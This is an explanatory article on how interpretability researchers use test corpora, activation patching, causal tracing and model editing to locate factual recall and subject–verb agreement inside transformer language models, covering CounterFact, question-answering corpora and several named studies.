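# Locating factual recall, syntax, coreference and paraphrase inside language models with test corpora

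## How test sentences are used to locate a behaviour in a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. It learns grammar and facts, such as the names of capital cities, during training, which stores them somewhere among millions or billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out where. A common method uses a probe corpus, which is a set of sentences chosen to call up one behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject. Researchers run the model on these sentences and look for the parts of the network on which the behaviour depends. The claim that particular parts carry the behaviour is called a localisation, as is the procedure that leads to it.

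Researchers have applied this approach to four behaviours in particular. Factual recall is completing a prompt with the correct fact. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses the prompt "France, whose capital,", which the model should complete with "Paris". Syntax covers grammatical choices, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Coreference concerns who or what a pronoun refers to. In "The bottle did not fit in the bag because it was too big", "it" is the bottle, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the bag. Paraphrase concerns sentences with the same meaning but different wording, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has Paris as its capital".

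### What a transformer contains

The models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their design as a series of additions. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream.

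Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward block). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes in the residual streams at its own position and all earlier ones, weights them, and adds a weighted mixture to the stream at its own position. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It computes several thousand numbers, called neuron activations, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. Researchers attribute behaviours to components, which can be layers, heads, MLP blocks or neurons. A unit, by contrast, is a single coordinate of a layer's activation vector.

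At the last position, the model converts the final state of the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the logit of "are" is a sum of one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token, if we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A head's term measures its direct contribution to the logit, but not any indirect effect it had by changing what later components receive.

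Even a small model has many components to search. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines the open model Pythia-1b most closely. Each of its 16 layers has 8 heads and 8,192 neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

After "The keys to the cabinet", the model must predict a verb that agrees with "keys", but it makes this prediction at the position of "cabinet", a singular noun three tokens later. Only attention carries information between positions, so a working mechanism has to register whether the subject is singular or plural, move that information to the last position and favour the matching verb form there. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found signs of this transfer. When they altered the early layers at the subject noun's position, the predicted verb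 changed number to match. They also identified a single attention head that writes the subject's number into the residual stream along one direction.

### From a behaviour to a ranked list of components

Most studies follow roughly the same steps. The researcher specifies a behaviour, chooses sentences that elicit it, and chooses a contrast. The researcher then measures or alters the model's components one by one, ranks them by the size of the effect, and tests the top-ranked components on sentences that were not used to select them.

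The contrast usually takes the form of a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect. The older kind pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The author near the senators is good" and "The author near the senators are good", which suits a test of whether a model prefers correct grammar. To study mechanism, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) instead pairs two grammatical beginnings that require different continuations. "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". Only the subject's number changes, and the distracting plural "senators" appears in both.

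Researchers often generate sentence pairs from a template, a sentence frame whose slots they fill from word lists. Yao and colleagues generated 400 pairs for finding components and another 192 for evaluating them, using only nouns and verbs that form a single token. They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the correct verb in both sentences. This avoided rewarding their models early in training, when they favoured singular verbs whatever the subject and would have scored half marks if each sentence were counted separately.

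Many studies also discard the items that the model gets wrong, on the grounds that they contain no behaviour to locate. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, a study of verb agreement across languages. They also required the two competing verb forms to differ only in their last token, and they began with 34 languages and ended with 29. They acknowledge that, because of the filtering, the results describe how a model conjugates when it succeeds and do not measure its competence in the language.

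The held-out test guards against a ranking that reflects the particular words in the corpus. *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) for comparing localisation methods, goes further than most, with separate training, validation and public test items plus a private test set. For one of its tasks, the private set contains names and objects that are not in the public training or test data.

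### Reading, responding and intervening

What a researcher measures between choosing the contrast and ranking the components varies a great deal, and so does the strength of the conclusion.

The weakest evidence is that a property can be read from the model's activations. The researcher trains a probing classifier, a small separate model, to predict the property, such as whether the subject was singular or plural, from the vectors at some layer. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the language model may not use it. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), a classifier's accuracy on syntactic number rose after layer 7, which suggested that the information became available there, yet disabling the components found for agreement caused only small drops in performance. The paper suggests that several circuits may have been computing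 number redundantly, in which case the model was using the information even though disabling those components had little effect.

A second method compares a neuron's responses to different kinds of text. A neuron that is far more active on sentences than on lists of non-words may be involved in language. AlKhamissi and others chose neurons by the size of such differences, and Hanna and colleagues object to this kind of inference in their work. Some neurons have activations up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer, so they tend to show large differences on almost any comparison, and altering them badly harms the model's performance. The selection could have picked out these outliers, in which case the damage that followed would be weak evidence that the chosen neurons are involved in language.

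Intervention gives causal evidence because the researcher changes a component and sees whether the output changes. In ablation, the researcher replaces the component's activation with something uninformative. Setting the activation to zero is simplest but probably worst, since activations are seldom zero in normal running and a drop in performance may only show that the network has been pushed into a state it never otherwise enters. Replacing the activation with its average over many sentences disrupts the network less. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this removes only the information that varies across those sentences and leaves whatever they have in common. If half the subjects are singular and half plural, averaging removes the subject's number but keeps the information that there is a noun in that position.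 Other researchers add random noise to the input, as in the "causal tracing" of factual prompts.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run of the same model. Most of the later cases depend on this intervention.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the clean prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet". The logit difference is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It is 3 on the clean prompt, so the model gives "are" a higher logit, and −2 on the corrupted prompt, so the model gives "is" a higher logit. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with the output saved from the clean run. The logit difference is now 1, so the model gives "are" a higher logit even though the prompt contains "key".

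The patch has moved the model three of the five points that separate the two prompts:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the effect in this way, and Gidi and colleagues use the same fraction with a small constant added to the denominator for numerical stability. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. A head that works against the right answer scores below 0. Repeating the procedure for every head gives the ranking. The scores need not add up to 1, because patching one head also changes what the later components do.

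Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to use the logit difference rather than the probability of "are". First, a component that raises the logits of both verbs equally, perhaps because it detects that a verb comes next, does not change the difference. Second, components add to logits, whereas the same addition of 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is an even coarser measure, since a patch that moved the example's logit difference from −2 to −0.5 would have a recovery of 0.3 but no effect on accuracy.

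Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a weakness of the logit difference. A patch that only damages the model, so that it gives both verbs the same logit, brings the difference to 0. In the example, this would count as a recovery of (0 + 2) / 5 = 0.4, even though the patch restored no information about plurals. Looking at the two logits separately helps expose such cases.

### Necessary and sufficient

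Patching can run in either direction. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using a toy network in which a component C depends on A and B. If C works only when both A and B do, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C works when either does, restoring A is enough to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting A changes nothing because B still works.

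The second arrangement occurs in real models. Some attention heads act as backups and take over part of the work when the usual head fails, so an ablation makes the usual head look less important than it is. Sufficiency tests can have the opposite problem and make a component look more important than it is. A component in a late layer of the clean run has already received the results of all the earlier layers, so restoring it may restore the behaviour even if it only passed the answer along.

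Yao and colleagues report both sufficiency and necessity for the circuit they found in pythia-1b, which consists of one attention head and 18 neurons. They measure the difference between the log probabilities of two next tokens, which equals the difference between their logits. Averaged over the 192 evaluation pairs, this difference is +3.48 on the first sentence and −3.48 on the second. Copying the circuit's activations from the second sentence into the first lowers +3.48 to −2.29, and (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) gives a sufficiency of 83%. Replacing the same activations with their averages leaves a difference of +0.76, and (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 gives a necessity of 78%. These figures are high for so few components. However, Yao and colleagues chose and pruned the neurons partly by hand, and they do not claim to have found the complete mechanism, since a second head also carries some of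 the number signal.

### What the contrast isolates

The two prompts in the worked example differ in number and little else that matters, so the patch can transfer only number. If the researcher had instead swapped "keys" for another plural noun, "doors", the correct next word would be "are" in both prompts. The clean and corrupted logit differences would then be about equal, and the denominator of the recovery would be close to zero. To measure anything, the researcher would have to add the verb to the prompts and compare other next words, such as "missing" and "open" after "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The doors to the cabinet are". Components that carry the identity of the noun would then score high. The head that carries number would do the same thing in both runs, so patching it would change nothing and it would drop out of the ranking, even though the model still uses it.

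Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" would instead isolate the influence of the nearer noun. That noun does influence the fully trained pythia-1b, which fails only on pairs where the nearer noun and the subject differ in number.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, with factual prompts too, the components that patching finds depend on the altered sentence. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from the Italian version finds where the model represents the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it processes the landmark. Neither finds components that only encode that the answer should be a place, because this is true of all three prompts. Mueller and colleagues hold that the altered input largely defines the task, and their benchmark fixes one for each item so that methods are compared on the same task.

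The choice of output measure also matters. Gidi and colleagues scored heads both by the recovery of the contrast between two verb forms and by the rise in the correct form's logit alone. The single logit also works for languages whose verbs do not change with the subject. Among languages with inflected verbs, the important heads overlapped more under the contrast than under the single logit, so the choice of measure affects how much machinery these languages appear to share.

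### Circuits, faithfulness and overlap

A ranking of single components does not show whether the top of the list can do the job without the rest. For that, researchers assemble a circuit, a subset of components and of the connections (edges) between them, and ablate everything outside it. Methods for discovering circuits belong with the comparison of abilities; the score they aim at is called faithfulness, and it has the same form as the recovery:

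faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

In the same invented example, the full model scores 3 and the model with every component corrupted scores −2. If the circuit alone scores 2.5, it recovers 4.5 of the 5 points between them, so its faithfulness is 0.9. Hanna and colleagues interpret a value below 1 as a sign that the circuit is missing edges that help with the task, and a value above 1 as a sign that it is missing edges that hinder it.

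The faithfulness score depends on the ablation as well as on the circuit. If average activations replaced the corrupted ones, the fully ablated model might score 0, favouring neither verb. The same circuit, if it still scored 2.5, would then have a faithfulness of 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. Miller and colleagues list six such choices, including the replacement value and whether to ablate at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

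To ask whether two behaviours use the same machinery, a researcher can find a circuit for each and count the edges they share. Edge overlap, also known as intersection over union or the Jaccard index, is

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Suppose one circuit has 100 edges, another has 60, and 20 belong to both. Together they have 140 distinct edges, so the overlap is 20 / 140, or about 0.14. A difference in size also lowers the overlap. Even if all 60 edges of the smaller circuit were in the larger one, the overlap would be only 0.6. Hanna and colleagues therefore also test how well the circuit for one task performs another.

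## CounterFact: fact-completion prompts and causal tracing

Factual recall has the best-known localisation of the four behaviours. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The prompts came from CounterFact, a corpus they built mainly to test whether they could change facts inside a model. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall the fact at the last token of the subject's name rather than at the end of the prompt.

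### What a record contains

A CounterFact record starts from a fact with a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject could be the Space Needle, the relation the city where it stands, and the object Seattle. A template with a slot for the subject then gives the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The record also has a false object, such as Paris. Meng and colleagues drew the false objects from those that occur with the same relation, so the false object for a city prompt is usually another city.

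CounterFact has 21,919 records, with 20,391 different subjects but only 749 different objects. Its facts and templates come from ParaRel, an earlier set of paraphrased prompts that other researchers used to look for "knowledge neurons". Each record adds two paraphrases of its prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which share the true object. Causal tracing needs only the original prompt and the true object, while the added prompts are for testing edits to the model. If a researcher edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also do so when the prompt is reworded, and it should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

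Researchers first filter out facts that the model does not know. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each prompt and kept the fact if the model named the true object before any other capitalised word. They then used everything up to the object as the prompt, including the words the model had generated. This made the prompts more fluent but made a few unsuitable. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) reports eight that contain the word "not", such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", where "French" still counts as correct. Other prompts give the answer away, like one that ends "plays the sport of ice".

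The answer also has to begin with the next token, because tracing measures the probability of a single token. This is simplest when the whole answer is one token. Llama 2 models split names into smaller pieces, so for them Saynova and colleagues accepted any prediction of more than three characters that matched the start of the answer, such as "Constantin" for "Constantinople".

### Causal tracing

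Causal tracing is activation patching with noise in place of a second sentence. The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that enter the first layer at the subject's tokens. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, but the model can no longer tell which landmark they describe, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run uses the same noise, except that the researcher overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual. Two differences summarise the result:

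total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, noisy)

indirect effect = P(answer, restored) − P(answer, noisy)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of causal tracing on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For a prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.399.

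The researcher repeats the third run for each token at each layer. Prompts differ in length, so Meng and colleagues grouped the tokens by role (the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the token after the subject, and so on) and averaged the indirect effects within each group.

Causal tracing tests sufficiency, like any patching from a clean run into a corrupted one. The noise doesn't corrupt the relation, so components that only represent that a city should come next will tend to score close to zero. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. When the two standard deviations were equal, the answer's probability hardly fell, which left little to restore. The pattern held with other noise distributions and when they also corrupted the token after the subject.

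### The two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 known facts. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%, and the noise cut this to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual-stream state recovered a good part of the loss in two places. One was at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from the final state at that position. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average gain peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0), at 8.7 percentage points out of a total effect of 18.6. The paper's appendix instead gives a restored probability of 15.0% there, a gain of only 6.5 points, so the height of the peak is less certain than its position.

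To see which components had built up the state at layer 15, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, and the results therefore localise recall only to a band of layers. At the last subject token, restoring MLP blocks raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, with the best group centred on layer 17, compared with 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring the layers around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%.

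Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early states work through the MLP blocks above them. They restored a state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values produced no such difference between layers. This is better evidence for the MLP blocks' role than the restoration scores alone, because it shows that the clean information has to pass through them.

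From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP blocks receive an encoding of the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

Some facts do not fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". These exceptions make sense because each token identifies the company on its own, but an edit or ablation that always targets the last subject token would miss the decisive token in such cases.

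### Other architectures

Meng and colleagues found a similar early site in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but in both models attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token than it had in GPT-2 XL. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined this in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They used 100 CounterFact prompts whose objects the models predicted correctly.

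In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP blocks at the last subject token had the larger effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers had notably high effects. Choe and colleagues then picked the attention layer and the MLP layer where the effects were most concentrated, and severed each in turn by holding its output at the noisy value. The table shows how much this lowered the average indirect effect, as a percentage rounded to the nearest whole number.

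| Model | MLP layer severed | Attention layer severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70 | 31 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84 | 0 |

On this test, Qwen looks like the other models, with MLP blocks dominating in all of them. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the test. They argue that information carried by attention can take another route when one layer is blocked, so severing a single attention layer understates its role.

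They tried a harsher intervention, setting the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the last subject token. They counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early MLP layers lowered this count substantially in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention layers also lowered it substantially. But zeroing is a crude form of ablation, and the count measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, not whether it completes the fact.

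The results suggest that Qwen models depend on early attention as well as on MLP blocks, but they do not show that Qwen stores its facts in attention. Early attention may simply gather the words of a name, since no MLP block can recognise the landmark at "Needle" until attention has brought over the information that the previous word was "Space". Meng and colleagues similarly suggested that GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, may have to gather the name within a layer or two. Choe and colleagues object that the number of layers cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 Small has only 12 and showed no clear attention effect when they restored activations.

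The results also do not divide neatly by model family. GPT-2 Large also showed a sizeable contribution from early attention, and LLaMA-3.2-3B lost most when its early attention layers were zeroed. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the Qwen or LLaMA models they were trained from, which suggests that the pattern depends on the base model and that later training did little to change it. Choe and colleagues leave the cause open.

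### Recall or a good guess

In all of these traces, a correct completion counts as a recalled fact. Saynova and colleagues point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it learned where she was born or because it guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. If such guesses are common, an average over correct completions mixes them with recall.

They built a method called PRISM to separate the cases, using three criteria. The first is whether the model is completing a fact at all, which requires an answer of the right type, such as a place after "was born in". The second is confidence. An answer has to be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and one that appears for a single paraphrase counts as guesswork. The third is whether the model could have reached the answer by a shortcut. Saynova and colleagues flag an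 answer in any of these cases:

- it overlaps with the subject's name;
- the model also gives it, among its top ten, when asked where the name is common;
- the model also gives it, among its top ten, when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

They also use the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a threshold of 1,000, as a rough guide to whether the model could have memorised the fact.

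When they inspected the 1,209 CounterFact items known to GPT-2 XL, they could apply only the third criterion, because the set has one prompt per fact and so gives no measure of confidence. They reported 510 items that may rest on heuristics and 478 that may be exact recall. Their counts allow a fuller breakdown:

| Page views of the subject | Shortcut flagged | No shortcut flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
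| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| No figure | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

The two headline figures, 42% and 40%, are for the 510 "heuristic" items and the 478 exact-recall items. The other 221 items belong to neither group. The table also shows that 338 of the "heuristic" items concern subjects popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact. A flag means a shortcut was available, but the model may still have recalled the fact. If page views are a good guide, exact recall could therefore account for as many as 816 items. It could also account for fewer than 478, since that group may include lucky guesses. The paper reports name bias in 92.5% of the 205 items about people, but the 175 flagged items are 85% of them.

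Some of the flagged items are poorly suited to causal tracing anyway. For 22 of the 1,209, adding noise to the subject made the original answer more likely, and 18 of these had a prompt that suggests its own answer. For example, GPT-2 XL always completed "is affiliated with the religion of" with "Islam". Restoring a clean activation on such an item cannot show where the model recalls a fact about the subject.

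To see whether the distinction matters for localisation, Saynova and colleagues built new sets of examples and traced 1,000 of each type in GPT-2 XL. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect so that items with high probabilities would not dominate. For exact recall, the effect peaked clearly in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, as Meng and colleagues had found. For heuristics, no position stood out. For guesswork, and for ordinary text with no fact to complete, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions. A small classifier given only the tracing results for GPT-2 XL identified which of the four types an item belonged to 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

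A roughly equal mixture of the three fact-completion types still produced the familiar peak at the last subject token, even though about two thirds of the items came from types that do not show this peak clearly on their own. An average over CounterFact could therefore look the same whether nearly all its items involve recall or only a third do.

The types differ in other ways that could affect the traces. The heuristic examples use invented names, so the model has no stored fact to recall, whereas the flagged CounterFact items mostly concern real people, places and products. The experiment therefore does not show what the model does with the 338 items where both recall and a shortcut are possible. The exact-recall examples for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts. Confidence is also a confound, since the last token had larger effects when Saynova and colleagues traced examples with low probabilities.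 Still, the mid-layer site shows up most clearly on the items most likely to involve recall. This supports the 2022 finding, but it is also a reason not to treat every correct CounterFact item as an instance of it.

### A "memory head" for capital cities

Even true recall may use different components for different kinds of fact. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) studies prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For example, the model is told that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. It can answer Warsaw from memory or London from the prompt. Combining 248 country–capital pairs in this way gave 62,992 prompts.

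Yu and colleagues measured how much each attention head's output directly adds to the difference between the two cities' logits, instead of using causal tracing. They shortlisted heads that consistently favoured the memorised city and chose the one that changed the most answers when they rescaled it on 200 tuning examples. In Pythia-1.4b this was head 7 in layer 15, which they call a memory head. They multiplied the vectors the head copies by −0.7, which reverses and slightly weakens its contribution. Over all the prompts, answers from memory fell from 43% to 4%, and answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%.

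This is a large effect for one head out of 384. Strengthening the head did much less, raising the share of answers from memory only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks may limit what attention can do. That would fit the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed, in which attention passes on what the MLP blocks have retrieved.

The head's effect did not carry over to CounterFact. Yu and colleagues put a false statement before each prompt, as in "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by", and rescaled the same head by the same factor. Answers from memory and answers from the prompt both became less common, and the model gave more answers that were neither. If the head chose between memory and context in general, answers from the prompt should have become more common as answers from memory became less common.

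This head's strongest output directions favour geographical words, so Yu and colleagues think it may handle one field of knowledge. That is plausible but not established, because the new test changed the wording of the prompts as well as the topic and kept a scaling factor tuned on capitals. Either way, "memory head" is too broad a name. The capitals corpus has only one relation and one template, so tests on it could not have distinguished a head for memorised facts from a head for place names.

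### Does editing confirm the localisation?

Meng and colleagues offered a second kind of evidence for their mechanism. If middle MLP blocks store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. The key is the block's neuron activations at the last subject token, and the value is what the block adds to the stream. ROME first searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the false object. It then changes W so that the subject's key k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible:

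new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the target value and the current one.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one on a rounded 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. On neighbouring prompts, it gave the true object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and generalisation to paraphrases peaked at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement between the editing results and causal tracing as support for both.

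The agreement is between averages, and Hase and colleagues checked whether it holds for individual facts. Tracing places some facts in GPT-J outside the layers that editing methods normally change. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where that fact has a large tracing effect. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each at several layers between the first and the last. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false object, as a share of the possible rise. To measure the tracing effect for each fact and layer, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers and took the largest effect across tokens.

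They then used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in editing success each factor explains, expressed as R², which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For ROME, the choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Both together gave 0.948, so once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1 percentage points of the variation. At layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects tended to be slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

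ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, and such low variation among the facts at a given layer might hide a real relationship between tracing effects and editing success. But the result was similar for success on paraphrases, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores and left more for tracing to explain. Tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The most that tracing added to explaining how well the edits met their goals was 3.2 points. This was for fine-tuning five layers so that the model gives the true answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL and for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

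This result refutes the idea that tracing a particular fact identifies which layer to edit. It also weakens ROME's success as evidence for the localisation, because edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect. The tracing results could still be right. Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing reveals where the model carries factual information, while editing shows where an intervention can best override it. Saynova and colleagues defend their use of causal tracing on the same grounds. The regression also compares only MLP layers with one another, so it does not test the claims that the last subject token matters more than other tokens or that MLP blocks matter more than attention.

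Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact, which would partly explain why edits work in so many places. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the fact, but not whether it held the fact before the edit. Choe and colleagues advise targeting attention more than MLP blocks when editing Qwen models, based on their tracing results, but this advice still needs to be tested with an editing experiment.

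## TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA: locating recall with questions

CounterFact prompts stop just before the answer, which suits causal tracing, but people usually ask for a fact with a question. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA are large question corpora that are closer to ordinary use. They were designed to test how well systems answer questions, not to find where a model stores the answers, which causes problems when researchers use them for localisation.

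### Where the questions come from

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected 95,956 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Enthusiasts wrote the questions for other enthusiasts. The questions average 14 words, and a sample of 200 averaged 1.77 entities each. Many give several clues. One asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City, although the last clue alone is enough to identify Brigham Young. TriviaQA also supplies documents that contain the answers, because it began as a reading test. Studies of recall leave these out so the model must answer from memory.

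*Natural Questions* (2019), by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, uses real, anonymised queries to Google's search engine. For each query, an annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer of one or more entities, or recorded that the page had none. The training set has 307,373 examples. Google puts the human upper bound for selecting the short answer at 76% on F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrong answers, so a model's answer that is marked wrong may sometimes be defensible.

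PopQA is closer to CounterFact. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) turned facts sampled from Wikidata, a public database of subjects, relations and objects, into about 14,000 questions. Each of the 16 relations has one handwritten template, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" The team also wanted obscure subjects, because famous ones dominate corpora like Natural Questions, so they recorded each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often people discuss it on the web.

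### Why questions are harder to trace

Causal tracing tracks the probability of one token, but the answer to one TriviaQA question is "The Guns of Navarone", which is several tokens long. The first token is probably "The", which begins many other titles, so its probability is weak evidence of whether the model has recalled the film. Adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens does not fully solve this, because once the model has "The Guns of", it can easily predict the rest without the question.

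Many questions also have several accepted answers. TriviaQA accepts Wikipedia's alternative names for an entity, and PopQA accepts every object that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation, so a question about a person's occupation can have several correct answers. If a patch moves probability from one accepted answer to another, a researcher who tracks only the first will mistake the shift for a loss of recall.

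Corrupted prompts are also harder to construct. A PopQA template can take another subject, although the new name may have a different number of tokens. The question about Brigham Young has no obvious partner with the same words in the same positions and a different answer. Adding noise to the subject avoids the need for a partner, but this question has three clues, and corrupting one leaves the others intact. Averaging over questions is also difficult because they vary in length, and some have no single subject whose last token can be aligned across questions. The questions also mix relations. The head that Yu and colleagues found for capital cities did not act the same way on CounterFact, so an average over directors, capitals and colours could hide components that serve only one of these relations.

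### Signals about truthfulness

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, avoid most of these problems by measuring how well a model's activations predict whether its answer is correct. They let the model answer in its own words, label each answer correct or hallucinated (false), and train a probing classifier on the activations from the finished answer. They then investigate where the classifier's evidence comes from. The study covers 12 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It uses 2,000 training and 2,000 test questions from each of PopQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

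One example question is "What is the capital of South Carolina?", which the model answers with a sentence beginning "It is Columbia". Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the key tokens in each question ("South Carolina" and "capital") and answer ("Columbia"). In a manual check, GPT-4o was more than 95% accurate for each kind of token.

Their first intervention, attention knockout, zeroes the attention weights from later positions to the key question tokens in every layer up to the one that feeds the classifier. The answer's text stays the same, but the model can no longer use those tokens while processing it. They call an item question-anchored if this changes the classifier's prediction and answer-anchored if it doesn't. The classifier's probabilities shifted substantially for question-anchored items and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Blocking random question tokens had little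 effect on either group.

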